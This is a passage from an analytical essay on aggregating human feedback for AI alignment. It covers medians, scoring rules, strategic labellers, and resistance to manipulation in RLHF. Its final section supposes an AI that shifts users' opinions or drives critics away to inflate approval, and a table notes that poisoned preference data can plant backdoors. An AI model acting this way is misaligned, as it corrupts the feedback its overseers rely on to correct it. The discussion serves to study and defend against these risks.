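In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that a constraint guaranteeing each person or group a minimum level of welfare works like extra weight on whoever would otherwise fall below it. They acknowledge that these settings "concentrate power in whoever sets them", but argue that RLHF already gives similar power to whoever chooses the labellers, and that an explicit setting is easier to contest. That is plausible, although they did not test whether reviewers notice an altered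 constraint more often than an altered dataset.

### Asking many people for one number

A developer can avoid relying on one person by asking many people for the number and combining their answers. Suppose 99 people name 10% as an acceptable refusal rate and one names 100%. The mean is 10.9%, while the median, the middle answer when sorted, is 10%.

Averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate. If 99 people's answers average 10% and the hundredth person wants 10.5%, an honest answer would raise the mean to only 10.005%. Answering 60% would raise it to exactly 10.5%.

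If everyone exaggerates, the limits of the scale can decide the result. Suppose half of the people want 8% and the other half want 12%, so the honest mean is 10%. The first group answers 0% to pull the mean down, but the second group can answer 24% to bring it to 12%. The first group can't answer less than 0%, so the second group gets the mean it wants. Averages of small rates therefore favour people who want larger ones.

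The median removes this incentive if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has an ideal number and likes the result less the further it moves from that number in either direction. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, trace this condition to work by Hervé Moulin. Suppose the median is 10% and someone wants 15%. Raising their answer to 100% wouldn't change the median, because their answer is already above it. Lowering their answer below 10% could only move the median further from 15%. Even a group that coordinates its answers can't make all its members better off.

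The same reasoning works for any fixed position in the ordered list. A developer who wants to be cautious about refusals could use the twentieth-lowest answer instead of the median, and people would still have no reason to lie.

The condition can fail, because someone who thinks it is arbitrary to refuse only some borderline requests might prefer both 0% and 100% to any rate in between. The median also doesn't protect against fake participants. Twenty fake answers of 100% move the median up by ten places among the honest answers, and a majority of fake answers can set it anywhere.

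The median also ignores how reliable people are. Hao and Duan study workers who report, for example, how likely it is that a road is congested. They prove that even if everyone is honest, the median's total shortfall relative to the most accurate worker can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their method gives more weight to workers who have been accurate in the past. It keeps workers truthful, and its shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. But it requires learning the truth later, which is possible for congestion if the road has sensors, but no sensor can measure the right refusal rate.

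### Statistics that people can report truthfully

When a report is about a fact that someone can check later, a developer can pay for accuracy. Suppose a moderator reports a number x as a prediction of an uncertain outcome, and the payment falls by the squared difference between x and the outcome. The moderator's expected loss is

(x − mean)² + variance

where the mean and variance describe the moderator's own beliefs about the outcome. The loss is smallest when x is the mean, so the moderator does best by reporting it honestly. If the payment falls by the absolute difference instead, the best report is the median.

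No payment of this kind, based on one outcome, can elicit a variance directly. Someone certain that the outcome will be 0 and someone certain that it will be 1 both believe the variance is 0, so a payment that elicited the variance would have to make 0 the best report for both. A third person, who considers the two outcomes equally likely, expects a payment for each report that is the average of what the other two expect. Reporting 0 would therefore be best for this person too, even though the variance under their belief is 0.25. For a similar reason, such a payment cannot directly elicit the average of the worst 5% of cases.

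A developer can get around this by asking for two means. If a moderator expects answers to average 200 words and the squared length to average 50,000, the variance is 50,000 − 200² = 10,000, which gives a standard deviation of 100 words.

Often nobody can check the answer, as when people report how offensive a joke is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that pay people in ways that encourage honest answers to subjective questions. But payments work only on people who care more about the money than about steering the model.

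### Several linked numbers

Medians cause problems when one number limits another. For example, three people might choose what share of a model's answers should be in each of three languages.

| Person | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Ben | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Chloe | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The medians add up to only 90%. A developer could scale them up to 33.3% each, but Ana could then get a result closer to what she really wants by misreporting her preferences. If she asks for 64% English, 26% Spanish and 10% French, the scaled result is about 35%, 30% and 35%, which reduces the total distance from her true preferences from 53 percentage points to 50.

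A person's preferences about two rates can depend on each other even when the rates themselves don't. For example, someone may accept more refusals only if the rate of harmful responses falls. *Aggregation* calls preferences separable when a person's view on one issue doesn't depend on the others. If people with separable preferences vote on each yes-or-no issue separately, they have no reason to lie, but they may all prefer some other combination of outcomes to the result. *Aggregation* warns that preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness often aren't separable.

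### Strategic labellers

People can exaggerate in pairwise comparisons too. Suppose three labellers rank three answers B, A, C from best to worst, and two rank them A, B, C. If each answer scores a point whenever a labeller prefers it to another, B gets 8 points, A gets 7 and C gets none. If the two who like A best lie and say that C is better than B, B falls to 6 points and A wins.

This scoring rule is the Borda count, and Kim and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry rewards rank answers in the same order. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that this gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

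*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate a separate reward function for each labeller and maximise the average. In one example, answer A has half a unit of each of two features, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. One labeller values only the first feature, and the other only the second.

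| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second labeller, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total, both honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| First labeller, pretending to dislike the second feature | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The lie makes the system choose B. The first labeller gains 0.25, while the second loses 0.5. In the worst case, one dishonest labeller can destroy almost all of the benefit to the group.

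Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labellers, any method that never rewards lying can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, or 20% with five. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which says that such a method must either let one fixed person decide or choose between two fixed options. Either can be very bad for everyone else.

They propose a compromise that takes the median of the labellers' estimated weights on each feature and allows for uncertainty in those estimates. A labeller may still gain by lying, but the bound on the gain roughly halves when every labeller provides four times as many comparisons. The guarantee holds only if the model can combine any achievable average of one feature with any achievable average of the others. The language mix doesn't meet this condition because more English leaves less room for Spanish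 and French.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about ordinary pooled RLHF. In their model, each labeller always picks the option they prefer, and the system later faces the same mix of choices as in training. The trained system then serves everyone, on average, as well as if it copied a random labeller on each choice. Lying about a choice only makes the system more likely to pick the option the liar dislikes.

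The two results differ because Kleine Buening and colleagues let the system always pick the option with the highest total, so a small lie can change the winner. Wojtowicz and colleagues let it choose with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so no lie can completely change the result. A small β makes the second system behave more like the first. Copying random labellers can badly hurt a minority who care intensely about something most people mildly oppose. The loss was limited in the four datasets Wojtowicz and colleagues examined, which include choices about kidney allocation and chatbot answers.

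Kim and colleagues combine pairwise labels with a limit on what any group can gain. For each answer, they find its lowest share of the vote against any other answer. People who like an answer best would vote for it in every comparison, so they can't make up more than this share of the population. The system then gives each answer in proportion to its upper bound.

In the earlier example with five labellers, A's lowest share is 40%, B's is 60% and C's is zero, so the system gives A 40% of the time and B 60%. If A's supporters falsely claim that C is better than B, B's share against C falls from 100% to 60%. B's lowest share was already 60%, so the lie doesn't change how often the system gives A or B.

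Lies can still work in other cases. Kim and colleagues prove that a group making up a share w of the population can't push its favourite answer above (w + 1)/2, however it misreports. This is a weak bound for small groups, because it allows a group of 20% to reach 60%. A tighter bound uses the answer's highest possible share of supporters, u:

u / (u + 1 − w)

If that share is 30%, the group of 20% can reach only 27%.

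They also simulated manipulation using rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. A group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite film's share by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning from human feedback. With one setting of their method, the gain was less than 0.1 points. But the method gives more weight to unpopular films. People preferred the choice from its most proportional setting to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF.

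These results show what labellers could gain by lying but don't measure how often they lie. Hao and Duan cite studies in which many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave false answers to screening questions to get better-paid tasks. But someone who lies to get a job may still label honestly once hired.

### When the AI influences the people it learns from

The methods above assume that people form their views independently of the system that learns from them. An AI that talks to its users every day could change those views. If it persuades everyone to accept a refusal rate 2 percentage points higher, the mean and median of their honest reports both rise by 2 points. Asking more people doesn't remove this bias, because everyone shares it.

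An AI can also change an average without persuading anyone. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users find its refusals acceptable. If half of the other 400 leave, approval rises from 60% to 75%. A developer who trains the model to increase approval could reward it for driving critics away. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes a related problem in content moderation, where users adapt their posts to get past a filter, which changes the data the filter later receives.

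Shah's argument that a well-designed system has no reason to rig its own evidence assumes a fixed reward. A system that must instead follow the average of people's current opinions can change what it has to do by changing those opinions.

Millidge's plan for updating an AI's moral beliefs proposes several safeguards against this. The AI's own values should forbid manipulation, and the part of the system that updates beliefs should be separate from the part that chooses actions. Every piece of moral evidence should have a record of where it came from, and a permanent log should allow people to reverse mistaken updates. Several validators that can prove they are independent should also check the evidence.

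Provenance records would expose fake participants and altered answers. But they wouldn't expose persuasion, because a person whose mind changed over months of conversation with an AI would give a genuine answer with a perfect record. Millidge acknowledges that no clear line separates helpful persuasion from harmful persuasion, and that a secure log doesn't guarantee that the right evidence goes into it. Reversing an update restores the system's earlier beliefs but doesn't restore the users' earlier opinions.

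Independence is also hard to maintain. Suppose each of five validators has a 20% chance of missing a manipulation. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If they all use the same AI to research the question, the chance could be as high as 20%. Proof that they work for different organisations wouldn't rule this out.

A developer could try to measure the influence by comparing users with similar people who haven't used the system. If users accept a 12% refusal rate and the comparison group accepts 10%, the system may have caused the difference. The comparison is most reliable when the developer assigns people to the two groups at random, but that becomes harder as the system spreads. People without access may also be influenced by it through friends and the news.

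### Which format is harder to corrupt

The answer depends on what the attacker or careless reviewer can affect. In the table, "proved" means that a mathematical argument supports the entry under the assumptions above, "measured" means that an experiment or simulation supports it, and "argued" means that only reasoning supports it.

| Condition | Harder to corrupt | Reason | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
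| Many people estimate a number with independent errors | Aggregate constraint | Errors shrink in the average | Proved |
| Reviewers make random mistakes and the true rate is near zero | Pairwise labels | False alarms swamp the rate, but the better answer still scores higher | Proved |
| People share a small bias and β is small | Aggregate constraint | Training magnifies the bias in comparisons | Proved |
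| An attacker controls a few per cent of the records | Aggregate constraint, unless the limit is tight | A rate moves by no more than the share of records controlled, but small amounts of poisoned preference data can plant backdoors | Proved for rates, measured for labels |
| An attacker can edit the developer's settings | Pairwise labels | One edit changes a constraint, while a dataset has many labels | Argued |
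| Reviewers check every change by hand | Aggregate constraint | People can read a constraint but not a whole dataset | Argued |
| People with single-peaked preferences choose one number | Aggregate constraint set by the median | Exaggeration doesn't help | Proved |
| People choose several linked numbers | Neither | Separate medians may not fit together, and scaling them rewards lying | Proved |
| A small group promotes its favourite answer | Pairwise labels with Kim and colleagues' method, compared with ordinary RLHF | The group's size limits its gain | Proved and measured |
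| The AI influences the people who give feedback | Neither | Honest reports carry the influence | Argued |
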